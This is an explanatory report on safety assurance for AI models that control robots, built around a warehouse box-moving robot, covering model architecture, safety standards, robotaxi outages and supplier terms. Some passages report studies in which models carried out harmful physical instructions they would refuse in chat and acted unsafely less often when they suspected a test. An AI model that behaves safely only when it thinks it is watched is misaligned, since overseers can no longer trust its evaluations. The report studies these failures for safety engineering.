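# Safety assurance for AI models in physical robots before deployment

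## How AI models are built into robots and who is responsible for safety

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that moves materials, parts or tools. For decades, technicians have programmed its motions in advance, and in most factories a fence has kept people out of reach while the robot repeated them. Companies increasingly use general AI models for part of that work. These models interpret camera images, plan the steps of a task or generate the movements themselves. The learned model or models that do this form the robot's AI core.

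An engineer can know where a robot arm will go when it runs a fixed program. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's manual for its inspectors, describes a robot's movement as predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. Companies buy an AI core for surroundings that change. Before such a robot starts work near people, someone therefore has to carry out safety assurance, which means producing evidence that a wrong output from the AI core will not injure anyone.

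The example from here on is a warehouse robot with a wheeled base and two arms. It takes boxes from shelves and carries them to a packing table. A purchased model chooses its actions. Order pickers, cleaners and technicians may walk into the aisles while it works. Some boxes hold paper tissues and others hold glass bottles of drain cleaner.

### From sensors to motors

A robot's sensors send readings to a computer called the controller, which sends commands to the motors of the arms, the base and the end-effector (the gripper or tool at the end of an arm). Some sensors, such as the encoders that track each joint, measure the robot itself, while others, such as cameras and laser scanners, measure its surroundings. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the path between readings and motors into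 perception, planning and control. Perception turns the readings into a description of the scene, such as a box on the second shelf and a person by the door. Planning selects the next step, and control converts that step into motor commands. The robot's movement changes the readings, and the process repeats.

An AI core can be used at any point on this path. In perception, it lets a robot recognise objects that nobody listed in advance. In planning, early systems gave a language model a fixed library of skills, such as going to a place or grabbing an object. The model then turned a request for a bottle of water from the kitchen into a sequence of those skills. A vision-language-action model (VLA) covers more of the path, mapping camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. One early VLA, RT-2, produces actions as tokens, much as a language model produces words. The later π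 series adds a separate network for continuous movement.

Where a model sits in the robot's control system determines what its mistakes look like. If the perception model misses a person, the planner and controller may both work perfectly and still drive the robot into them. A planning error tends to produce a smooth, accurate movement towards the wrong thing, whereas a vision-language-action (VLA) model can get the movement itself wrong and swing an arm too fast or too low. Kim and colleagues argue that no single check catches all of these errors. A filter that enforces distances and speeds cannot tell when the context makes it dangerous to hand someone a knife, and a model that can judge this cannot act quickly enough to prevent a collision. Theirs is a position paper, but the argument follows fairly directly from how the stages differ.

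### The Gemini Robotics 2 models

Google DeepMind's current robot models are an example of how one supplier splits the work. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced three of these models on 30 July 2026.

Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the planner. "ER" stands for embodied reasoning, which means interpreting a physical scene, planning steps and calling other software to carry them out. Gemini Robotics 2 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model that moves two-armed robots and whole humanoids. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a more compact VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, for sites where the network is slow or absent. Any developer can use the planner through Google's programming interface, but only early-access partners can use the two VLAs.

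The planner takes in text, images, video and audio, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a summary sheet of the kind known as a model card, lists text as its only output. Something else has to turn that text into motion. Google's *Robotics with streaming*, a guide for developers, sets out how:

1. The developer declares each thing the robot can do as a tool, meaning a function with a name, a description and parameters. One example is a "navigate" function that takes the name of a waypoint.
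2. The application streams camera frames, sound and text to the model.
3. When the model selects an action, it returns a tool call containing the function's name and the values to use.
4. The developer's own code receives the call, runs the matching robot function and reports the result, and the model then picks the next step.

Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that a VLA can be one of those tools. In the warehouse, the planner would send the VLA an instruction to lift a particular box, and the VLA would generate the arm movements.

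The code between planner and robot matters a great deal for safety because it controls which of the planner's calls reach the motors and what the planner receives afterwards. Google's sample program contains a placeholder that returns "success" for every call, which developers are meant to replace. If a developer left it in, the planner would go on to the next box even if the last one were still on the floor. The choice of tools the planner can call also determines where planning ends and movement begins. In Google's *Task orchestration*, the planner calls one function that sends an arm to given coordinates and another that opens or closes the gripper, with no VLA in between.

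The planner can register that someone has entered the aisle and change the plan, but it is too slow to keep a moving arm from hitting them. Google caps the planner's video input at one frame per second, and a frame alone does not trigger new reasoning, so developers following the guide send a short prompt with a new frame every second. Hansen and Xu report that when the model has to pinpoint the moment of an event in a video, it is off by 0.96 seconds on average. A person walking normally covers more than a metre in that time.

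The on-device model controls the robot's movements much more directly. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), it takes text, images and joint readings as input and outputs robot actions as numbers. Parada says that adapting it to a new two-armed body takes a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples. Because adaptation is this easy, a given robot may run an adapted model that the supplier has never evaluated.

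### Who controls what

Four parties usually share the work, although one company can take several roles. OSHA notes that some manufacturers and employers integrate their own robots.

| Party | What it controls | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Training, evaluation, updates and documentation of the model | Sells the model that chooses the actions |
| Robot manufacturer | Arms, base, motors, controller and built-in safety functions | Builds the two-armed machine |
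| Integrator | Choice of parts, connecting software, safeguards, risk assessment | Turns machine and model into a box-moving application |
| Site operator | Layout, loads, access, training, maintenance | Runs the warehouse and employs the people in it |

Safety standards have long distinguished between a robot's manufacturer and its integrator. *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 treats the robot as partly completed machinery, and Part 2 (ISO 10218-2) covers the completed machine, after an integrator has fitted it with tools and installed it for a purpose. OSHA's guidance likewise makes the integrator responsible for completing a risk assessment before the robot goes into service and giving the results to the employer. The employer must then check the work and keep the installation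 as the integrator left it, for instance by comparing checksums of the safety settings to see whether anyone has changed them. The guidance is based on a 2012 US standard that predates the current ISO edition, but it divides responsibility in much the same way.

Model suppliers fit this scheme less well. ISO names designers, manufacturers, suppliers and integrators among those who must cooperate, but companies that train robot models are covered only by the general term "suppliers". Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* documentation makes developers responsible for maintaining a safe environment around the robot, and the terms of use prohibit safety-critical applications. An integrator that builds on such a model is responsible for a component that it did not train and, if the model runs on the supplier's servers, cannot inspect.

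### Hazards, risks and safety functions

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as an arm that can strike someone, a gap between robot and shelf where a leg can be crushed, or a box that can fall. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. A box held two metres up is a hazard whether or not anyone is in the aisle, but the risk is far lower when the aisle is empty.

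A safety function is a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists what the specification of a safety function must contain, including the event that triggers it, the reaction that brings about a safe state, and how reliable it has to be. For the warehouse robot, the trigger might be a laser scanner detecting a person within a set distance. The reaction would be to brake the base and halt the arms, and the safe state would be a stationary robot still holding its box.

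The performance level (PL) grades the reliability of a safety function from a to e. NewTec, a German engineering firm, explains that a higher required level means the function must reduce the risk by more. Part of the grade depends on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. BSI counts a failure as dangerous if it prevents the safety function from operating when needed, or makes it less likely to operate. A scanner that stops the robot for no reason has not failed dangerously. A probability of one in a million per hour works out at about one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous running. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2023), the standard for these levels, also covers the architecture of the circuit, its ability to detect its own faults, and how engineers develop its software. The safety integrity level (SIL) is a parallel scale that uses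 numbers instead of letters. ISO relates the two scales to each other, and its robot standard gives examples of determining either one.

These grades apply to individual safety functions, not to a whole robot or to a model's general competence. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written for the previous generation of models, describes how they stop when they detect people entering the work area, and adds that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Parada reports that ER 2 does better than its predecessors on benchmarks of this ability. But a benchmark score is a share of test cases, and it cannot be converted directly into a failure rate for the whole chain from sensor to brake.

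### The application as the unit of assessment

In the scope of the machinery standard, ISO (2023) states that the standard does not specify which safety functions a particular robot needs, or at what level. A risk assessment of the application has to determine both, and the application includes the robot, its tools, load, task and surroundings.

The risk a robot poses depends on how it is used. ISO gives the example of one arm handling a small hot metal bolt or a large box of paper tissues. The bolt can burn someone, but the tissues hardly can. For the same reason, ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot". An integrator can validate an application in which people and a robot share a space, but cannot validate the robot alone. OSHA asks for separate assessments even for identical robots in the same plant, since one may stand next to a wall and another next to a walkway.

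The same reasoning applies to AI models, perhaps more strongly. Whether the numbers a VLA outputs are safe depends on the length of the robot's arm, what it is holding and who is nearby. Performance also varies between robots. Google DeepMind measured success rates for On-Device 2, after adaptation, of 75.6% on the Dexmate platform and 53.3% on the SO101. The tasks may have differed, and a failed task is not necessarily dangerous, but figures like these make it hard to treat success on one robot as evidence about another.

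Tests of the model by itself can still inform the assessment, but they don't replace it. If a supplier finds that its planner often misses people in dim light, every integrator with a dim warehouse should know. The integrator also has to consider how people might misuse the robot, because ISO 10218-2 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, according to a summary by ANSI, the US standards institute. This would surely include a picker reaching under a moving arm to save a falling box.

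### What raises the stakes

The presence of people within the robot's reach matters most, and designers do not always anticipate who those people will be. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during programming, testing or repair. In one case, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. With the reflector clean, the sensor signalled that the robot could resume, and the robot struck the worker even though every component had worked as its designers intended.

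A robot's load can be dangerous even when its arm is too weak to hurt anyone. The robot could drop a bottle of drain cleaner, for example, and OSHA warns that machines able to lift only 3 kilograms can be part of very dangerous applications. The harm may also be impossible to undo. Hansen and Xu present the planner's ability to retry a failed step as one of its strengths, which it is when the robot is handling tissues, but retrying can't undo an injury such as a crushed hand.

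A flaw in a shared AI model affects every robot that uses it. If 200 warehouse robots each have a stopping function that fails dangerously once in a million hours, one will fail about every seven months and the other 199 will be unaffected. But if their shared model fails to recognise a person kneeling behind a pallet, all 200 have that blind spot from the day they receive the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* product page advertises a single intelligence layer for any kind of robot, so the same flaw could appear in machines from several manufacturers.

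The warehouse robot meets all of these conditions and also moves on wheels. OSHA points out that arms on a mobile base can move between applications, so the surroundings in the risk assessment can change during a single shift. Google's streaming guide lists warehouse picking and packing as a use for the planner. Yet Google DeepMind evaluated On-Device 2 mainly on standing two-armed robots and places the risks of mobile platforms outside the model's current scope. An integrator who chose On-Device 2 to move the arms would have to produce the evidence about driving, and about reaching while driving, with little help from the supplier.

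## How robot safety differs from the safety of software-only assistants

The planner in the warehouse robot outputs only text, much as a chatbot does, so some of the safety work a supplier has done on its chatbots probably also protects the people around the robot. But much of a chatbot's safety comes from the conditions it works in, and few of those conditions exist in a warehouse.

Software-only assistants, whose outputs stay inside computers, include chatbots that answer questions and software agents that send emails, edit files or place orders for a user. Software agents have more in common with robots than chatbots do.

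### What counts as harm

A chatbot's output can be false, insulting or useful to a criminal, but it usually causes injury only if a person acts on it. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a US non-profit, describes that person as a bottleneck. If a chatbot tells an order picker that a heavy box is safe to lift alone, the picker can feel the weight and put the box down. When a warehouse robot plans a lift, its motors carry out the plan without a person making that check.

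Kim and colleagues divide the safety of robots that use general AI models into action safety, decision safety and human-centred safety.

Action safety concerns the robot's movement, including its force and speed and whether the robot hits anything. If an arm swings into a picker's shoulder at two metres per second, action safety has failed, whatever task the robot was doing.

Decision safety concerns whether an action suits the situation. For example, a robot might stack glass bottles of drain cleaner on a pile of soft tissue boxes, level with a packer's face. Stacking them there is dangerous even if the robot moves slowly, touches nobody and sets the bottles down gently.

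Human-centred safety concerns whether people can predict the robot and trust it to the right degree. A robot that swerves around a pallet without warning may startle a picker into the path of a forklift, even if it keeps its distance from the picker. People can also trust the robot too much. A picker who has seen it stop a thousand times may no longer look up before walking behind it.

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) distinguish two qualities that make movement easier to understand in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*. Motion is predictable if it matches what people expect once they know the robot's aim. It is legible if it lets people work out that aim early. For example, when two boxes stand side by side, an arm that reaches straight for one is predictable. An arm that first curves away from the other box is more legible, because a bystander can tell sooner which box it is reaching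 for.

Engineers know most about action safety, largely because they can define it formally. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot as physically safe if it never enters an unsafe set of states, F. This means that x(t) ∉ F at every time t, where x(t) is the physical state of the robot and its surroundings. For example, F might contain every state in which an arm is within half a metre of a person and moving faster than 0.25 metres per second. A controller can check sensor readings against such a rule many times a second.

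For the drain cleaner, F would have to cover what the bottles contain, how soft the boxes underneath are and who will lean on the pile later. Sinha and colleagues think that nobody can list all such rules in advance. They see no sharp line between physical safety and what they call semantic safety, which is close to decision safety. In more semantic cases, the judgement depends more on context and the harm tends to come later, as the bottles might stand for an hour before they fall.

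Limits on a robot's movement do not prevent many bad decisions. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) tested a robot arm whose safety checks limited only its speed and range. When instructed to, the model dropped vitamin tablets into a children's snack bowl while staying within those limits.

### When a harmless request becomes dangerous

Chatbot developers put much of their safety effort into training models to refuse harmful requests. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that refusal is not enough for robots. For example, its senior author, George Pappas, says in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not.

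Refusal works when something in the request marks it as harmful, as in a request for instructions to build a bomb. A request for a cup of tea contains no sign of danger, and the robot's movement may not either. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, an article by one of the paper's co-authors, points out that the kettle tilts and the water flows in the same way whether it lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Filters on instructions and on speed would both let the robot pour. The danger depends on where the hand is, so the robot has to detect the hand and respond to it while pouring. Similarly, in the warehouse, "put the box on the packing table" is harmless until a packer leans across the table to tape a parcel.

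People can also cause physical harm by manipulating the instructions that a robot receives.

Barez contrasts robots with chatbots, whose safety the article calls "absolute" because a model should not give out a bomb recipe no matter who asks. This overstates the difference, since whether a chatbot should discuss the maximum dose of a painkiller depends a lot on who is asking and why. But a chatbot gets most of its context as text, in the same conversation as the request, whereas a robot has to gather its context from its surroundings. Some of that context is no longer visible, or never was. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of a lid that someone loosened earlier, which the robot would have to remember, and spoiled milk, which a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect.

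Recognising a danger does not always stop a model from acting unsafely. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave models harmless-sounding instructions in hazardous laboratory and kitchen scenes. In most of the unsafe episodes, the model flagged the hazard before going ahead, so better perception alone would not have prevented those failures.

According to Penn Engineering, Robey and colleagues recommend written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that shows when an action is safe. The rules and the training both rely on the model's judgement. Barez puts more weight on safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. These layers would help, but they are imprecise. A zone around a person's hand keeps the robot's arm away, but hot water could still reach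 the hand, and the zone also prevents the robot from handing the person a cup.

### Undoing or interrupting an action

When a software agent deletes the wrong file, its operator can often restore a saved copy of the system, which engineers call a rollback. Robots have no general equivalent. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on VLA models, puts physical and possibly irreversible consequences first among the differences from text-only models. To return a box to its shelf, the warehouse robot has to make another movement past the same pickers, with risks of its own, and it can't undo the damage to a smashed bottle.

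Software agents take irreversible actions too. Nobody can recall a customer list once an agent has emailed it to a stranger, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment. So irreversibility distinguishes robots more clearly from chatbots than from agents. Agents still differ from robots because a software team can delay many of an agent's actions, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes.

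A robot's mistake can cause damage before a person has time to intervene. A box that slips from a gripper at a height of two metres reaches the floor in about 0.64 seconds (√(2h/g) = √(4/9.8)). Even if a supervisor noticed the fall and pressed a stop button in that time, the button would stop the arm but not the box. Li and colleagues add that automatic checks are also under time pressure, because a correct decision can be useless if it comes too late. They also warn that errors compound over a long task. A chatbot's user can read each answer before asking the next question, but a robot may misread a label and take ten more steps before anyone looks.

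The time pressure starts when the robot moves. Before it lifts a box, the robot can wait for a person's approval, just as a software agent can. But approval takes people, and many robots may need them at once. Waymo's robotaxis had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals. But they sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog built up, as Waymo explained in eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, and the delays added to the congestion.

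### When doing nothing is dangerous

A chatbot can safely decline most requests because declining changes nothing in the world. It can still cause harm, for instance when a parent asks what to do about a poisoned child. Stopping is a slightly less safe fallback for software agents, since one that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

Whether a robot can safely stop depends on where it is and what it is doing. A warehouse robot carrying a box can usually stand still safely, but it becomes a hazard if it stops across a fire exit. Some robots also fall over when they lose power.

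A robot can put people in danger by stopping. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the technology company Baidu stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan, according to police statements in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The police had no reports of injuries.

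*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, a Chinese news article published by 凤凰网 in July 2026, reports that about 80 to 100 cars stopped because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud service. The loss triggered a "minimum risk" strategy that stopped each car where it was, and several rear-end collisions followed. Each car apparently did what its designers had planned for a lost connection, but stopping in place was the wrong plan for a ring road. The same article describes a draft national standard, completed in June, that would require automated vehicles to respond sensibly on their own when a connection is unstable or remote help fails.

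### Failures across a fleet

Engineers use the term correlated failure when one cause makes many units fail together. Any part that a fleet has in common can produce it. Robots that share a model share its blind spots, for example, but these two outages had other causes. The Wuhan cars relied on the same cloud service and followed the same rule when they lost it, and the San Francisco cars depended on confirmation checks that could not keep up.

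Staffing plans can be badly wrong if they assume that robots run into problems independently. Suppose that 200 warehouse robots each need a person's help 1% of the time. If their problems are independent, two robots on average need help at any moment, and more than eight almost never do, so eight helpers would seem to be plenty. But if a power cut dims every aisle, all 200 may need help at once, leaving each helper with 25 robots. Sinha and colleagues make the related point that robots can overwhelm their operators by handing over control too readily.

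Assistants also share models, on a far larger scale, and a flaw in a popular chatbot can reach millions of users. But robots also share physical space, so a hundred robotaxis that stall at once can block the same few streets, while failed chatbot conversations do not block one another. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of frozen cars could obstruct emergency responders after an earthquake or during a fire.

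Shared software also has an advantage, because one update can correct a whole fleet, which isn't possible with human drivers. After the San Francisco outage, Waymo said it would strengthen the software across its whole fleet, Bloomberg reported. A robot that runs its model on board has to receive the update before it benefits, while a chatbot supplier can replace the model for everyone on its own servers.

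### Sandboxes, rollback and replay

Before release, a software team can test an agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where its actions have no outside effect. The team can save the copy's state, let the agent act, then restore the state and try again. It can also replay recorded sessions with a new version of the model. For physical robots, such safeguards can arguably provide only estimates of what would happen, though this is truer of some safeguards than of others.

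| Safeguard | Software agent | Warehouse robot | How much survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Runs the same software as the real system | Simulates the robot, boxes and people | An estimate |
| Rollback | Restores a saved state | Needs a second movement | Very little after an injury or breakage |
| Replay | Restarts from a saved state | Uses recorded sensor data | Enough to test single judgements |
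| Approval | Holds an action until someone agrees | Holds a movement before it starts | Nearly all, until the robot moves |
| Fixed limit | Blocks access to a file or account | Caps speed or force | All of it, if the limit works |

Replaying a recorded drive cannot test a new model on the whole drive if the new model would take a different path. Suppose the old model drove left around a pallet and the new model drives right. From that moment, the recorded camera images show the wrong side of the pallet, and nobody knows what the robot would have met on the right. Engineers can still use the old images to check whether the new model recognises a picker.

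Simulation can continue the drive, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the world. Sinha and colleagues observe that testing safety on real robots is unsafe, slow and expensive, so developers have to rely heavily on offline tests. They see making those tests trustworthy as the central difficulty. Alt acknowledges a significant gap between simulated and real liquids, glass and fabric. That gap matters a lot for an integrator whose robot carries glass bottles of drain cleaner.

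It seems that a simulator can be a fair guide to what a model will attempt, even if it is a poor guide to physical outcomes such as whether a bottle will break. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave six models harmful instructions in a simulation and on the matching real robot. When the models controlled the position of the grippers, the overall refusal rate was 19% in simulation and 18% on the robot. For three models controlling joint angles, the gap was wider, with rates of 31% in simulation and 41% on the robot.

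The claim also makes software testing sound more exact than it is. A sandbox copies the computer system but not the customers who will read the agent's emails. Alt found that three of the models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning included a suspicion that they were being tested, so a good result may be partly due to that suspicion.

Testing a model in chat can be a poor substitute for testing it in control of a robot. Three of the six models that Alt tested acted unsafely far more often when controlling a simulated robot than in chat, although the other three showed no measurable increase. Alt also cites earlier work in which software agents refused harmful requests in conversation and then carried them out by calling other software. So part of the problem seems to be the move from talking to acting, which software agents also make.

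### What robots have that assistants lack

Robots' physical limits provide some protections that have no close equivalent in software. An arm has a fixed reach and a maximum load, and it can only be in one place at a time, whereas a software agent can send ten thousand emails before anyone has read the first.

Engineers can also cap physical quantities, such as speed, whatever the model outputs. The energy of a moving arm is roughly ½mv², where m is the moving mass and v its speed. A 20-kilogram arm carries 40 joules at 2 metres per second, but only about 0.6 joules if the controller limits it to 0.25 metres per second. There is no comparable formula for the harm that text can do. Injury from a robot also depends on what hits whom, and where, but the speed cap removes most of the energy from any collision.

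Such caps are part of a much larger body of work. Sinha and colleagues list control barrier functions and reachability analysis among the established methods. Control barrier functions can adjust a command just enough to keep the robot out of a set of unsafe states, and reachability analysis can work out from which states the robot could no longer avoid that set. Engineers have used methods like these on autonomous vehicles, drones and space robots. The guarantees depend on a predefined unsafe set and an accurate enough model of how the robot moves, and Kim and colleagues warn that both assumptions often fail in unstructured surroundings.

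Even so, software-only assistants have few safety guarantees as firm as those for robots. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brscic and Scassellati, 2026) argues that existing guardrails for AI models mostly reduce risk in practice without guaranteeing how a model will behave. It proposes a remedy drawn from robotics, which is to control the model's behaviour over a whole interaction while the model runs.

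The Physical AI Safety Institute acknowledges that the literature on robot safety is rich, but says almost all of it covers narrow tasks where safety is clearly defined, such as not hitting a person who enters the workspace. That work applies fairly directly to the warehouse robot's swinging arm but helps much less with the drain cleaner on top of the tissue boxes, where the integrator also needs evidence about how the model makes decisions.

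## What integrators need from a model supplier

An integrator cannot gather all of that evidence alone, because only the supplier knows how it trained the model and which tests the model failed. Suppliers publish some of this information in model cards, but their terms of use leave most of the safety work and nearly all of the legal risk to the integrator.

### What suppliers now offer

Google broadly excludes safety-critical uses of its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2. Google DeepMind's model card lists healthcare, transportation, and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) contain the same exclusion and add that Google has not tested its robot models with every make of robot, that the models may act unpredictably, and that customers operate the hardware entirely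 at their own risk.

It is unclear whether this rules out the warehouse robot. On a narrow reading, Google forbids only giving the model a safety task, such as deciding when to brake for a picker. The planner could then choose boxes as long as other equipment protected people. On a broad reading, the exclusion covers any workplace where a malfunction could hurt someone, which includes nearly every warehouse with a two-armed robot. Google suggests warehouse picking as a use, which supports the narrow reading, but the exclusion's examples are whole industries, which supports the broad one. An integrator would want Google to confirm in writing which reading is correct.

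Google normally restricts preview products to evaluation and testing, but Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* exempt ER 2 when customers use it through the company's enterprise agent platform. This permission lets a warehouse run the planner commercially, but it is not evidence that the planner is safe near pickers. An integrator also cannot rely on the model to detect people and protect them, because Google DeepMind did not guarantee that this feature was safety-rated in its previous models.

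Google DeepMind states what it tested On-Device 2 on, mainly standing two-armed robots, and recommends several safety layers around the model. An embodied reasoning model would judge whether an action makes sense in context, while low-level controllers would plan collision-free paths and manage balance and force. The robot would also need safety mechanisms specific to its hardware. This documentation improves on Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) for the previous version, which recommended similar layers but didn't state a tested scope.

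NVIDIA distributes its GR00T robot models as files that companies can download and run themselves. NVIDIA's *Safety & Security* sheet for GR00T N1.6 describes the model as neither tested nor intended for critical applications that require functional safety, meaning safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Users have to add the safety mechanisms. Yet when NVIDIA (2026) released the next version, N1.7, in April, it advertised the model as "factory-floor ready" and gave the licence as the reason. NVIDIA's *EARLY ACCESS* post likewise describes the removal of a licensing barrier to production use, so "ready" seems to mean that the licence allows factories to use the model.

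Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π series, sells access to models on its own servers. According to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced a trial version in October, a customer uploads data, adapts a model on company-managed computers, and connects its robot to the adapted model over the internet. 中村 (2026) reports in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* that one partner, Ultra, packs warehouse orders. Customers still have to connect the robot, validate it on site and deal with failures.

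Intrinsic, which sells software for programming robots, describes the integrator's duties in more detail. Its *Robot Operating Terms of Service* require customers to test at key points, respond to malfunctions, train staff and inform people near the robot about its risks. They also prohibit use in environments with heightened risks of injury. The company warns in its *Technical Specifications* that its AI features will sometimes be wrong and that its documentation is not a comprehensive guide to safety.

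### What robot makers have asked for in public

Integrators have made few public requests of model suppliers. Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid robot that already works in warehouses. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, wants safety built into the robot and "validated across the entire system", according to eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans*. Johnson was promoting a partnership with NVIDIA at the time, and she did not specify in that statement what the supplier of an AI core should hand over.

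NVIDIA reports that Agility is building two NVIDIA products, the IGX Thor computer and the Halos OS software, into its own system for detecting people. Agility is therefore buying parts designed for safety functions separately from any general AI model.

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) classifies the arm for its four-legged robot Spot as partly completed machinery under European and UK law. Buyers in Europe and the UK agree to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the legal safety requirements, for their intended applications before they put the arm into service. They may depend on a model supplier for some of the evidence.

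Agility, Boston Dynamics, Apptronik and 1X do not appear to have published itemised lists of what they require from model suppliers. Integrators may negotiate these requirements in private contracts. Some robot makers have no outside model supplier. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* gives the example of Figure, which develops its own AI and has so far talked only about selling it together with its robots.

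### Ten requirements for the warehouse robot

Most of the following list is therefore inferred from engineering practice. The operating domain in the first row means the tasks, places, people and conditions the robot has been assessed for.

| Requirement | Hazard it addresses | Evidence that would satisfy it | Who can supply it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated operating domain | The robot works in conditions nobody assessed | Robots, tasks, lighting and people in the supplier's tests, compared with the site | Supplier for the model, integrator for the site | Legally required of the integrator for the application (EU, UK); inferred for the model |
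| Fixed model version | A different model moves differently | An identifier that matches in testing and operation | Supplier if hosted, integrator if downloaded | Inferred |
| Notice of changes | The integrator has no time to retest | A contractual notice period with both versions available | Supplier | Inferred |
| Response-time limit | The robot acts on an outdated picture | Delays measured on site, including the longest | Supplier for its servers, integrator for the whole path | Inferred |
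| Known failures | A blind spot leads to an injury | Conditions that cause errors, with error rates | Supplier, then integrator | Inferred |
| Test evidence | A dangerous error first appears near people | Methods, number of trials and dangerous outcomes | Supplier for the original model, integrator for the installed robot | Publicly requested by Agility, in general terms |
| Log access | An accident recurs because nobody found its cause | A complete record of a staged incident | Supplier and integrator | Inferred |
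| Defined interface to the safety layer | A misread command, or a blocked action that the model counts as done | A specification, and tests with wrong values | Supplier for outputs, robot manufacturer and integrator for the layer | Inferred |
| Incident reporting | One site's accident happens again elsewhere | Named contacts, deadlines and a practice report | Site operator, integrator and supplier | Inferred |
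| Continued support | A flaw stays unrepaired, or the model disappears | A contract with an end date and a duty to fix dangerous flaws | Supplier | Inferred |

### Operating domain, failures and tests

The tested scope of On-Device 2 is useful partly because it shows integrators that the tests left out driving. Google DeepMind also lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints among the model's weaknesses. An integrator could plan its own driving tests, or keep the base still whenever the arms move, which would make the robot more like the machines Google DeepMind tested.

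Google's privacy conditions further limit where its planner can be used. If the robot's cameras or microphones collect personal data, Google requires that identifiable people know about this and consent before they come near the robot. A warehouse can inform its pickers and get their consent fairly easily, but this is harder with a delivery driver who wanders in, so the operator has to control who enters the aisles.

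The published lists of known failures lack detail. Google DeepMind refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general-purpose model underneath ER 2, for ER 2's limitations. Google's developer guide is more helpful and mentions that lighting and low colour contrast can affect detection. NVIDIA warns of weaker performance when light and surroundings vary. But an integrator can do little with such general warnings. A useful entry would state, for example, that the planner missed 4% of kneeling people when the light fell below 50 lux. The integrator could then measure the light in each aisle and install lamps where it is too dim.

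Google DeepMind tracked collision rates for On-Device 2 on particular robots, but the model card contains only success rates. Collision rates would matter more for a safety assessment, because a robot can hit someone and still complete its task.

Some supplier evidence is too narrow to apply to other tasks. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026) is a version of GR00T that moves apples with a Unitree G1 humanoid. NVIDIA trained it on 402 demonstrations that people recorded by controlling the robot remotely. It then evaluated the model on the same task with a real G1, so the results are almost no help in predicting how a robot will handle boxes. NVIDIA describes the model as ready for commercial use, but tells developers to test it with data from their own application, both as a component and in the complete system.

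Once an integrator adapts a model to handle its own boxes, the supplier's results cover only the original model. The integrator can measure how often the adapted model makes a robot reach into a space where someone is standing. But *Understanding Robots* explains that customers of hosted services cannot see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an integrator using such a service would probably need the supplier's help to find out why this happens.

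### Versions, notice and support

Warehouse operators expect to keep a robot for years, but a hosted model may last only months. In its changelog, Google (2026) announced on 14 April that it would shut down the ER 1.5 planner on 30 April. It released the replacement, ER 1.6, the same day, so customers had 16 days to test it. Google later gave 32 days' notice before shutting down ER 1.6 on 31 August, 139 days after its release. At that rate, a robot in service for five years would need about 13 versions. Google had labelled these models as previews, which developers expect to be short-lived, but both versions of ER 2 are also previews.

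Developers can upgrade a robot's planning model in a minute by changing the model's name in their code. The new model may choose different routes or call the robot's functions in a different order, so the integrator has to reassess the robot.

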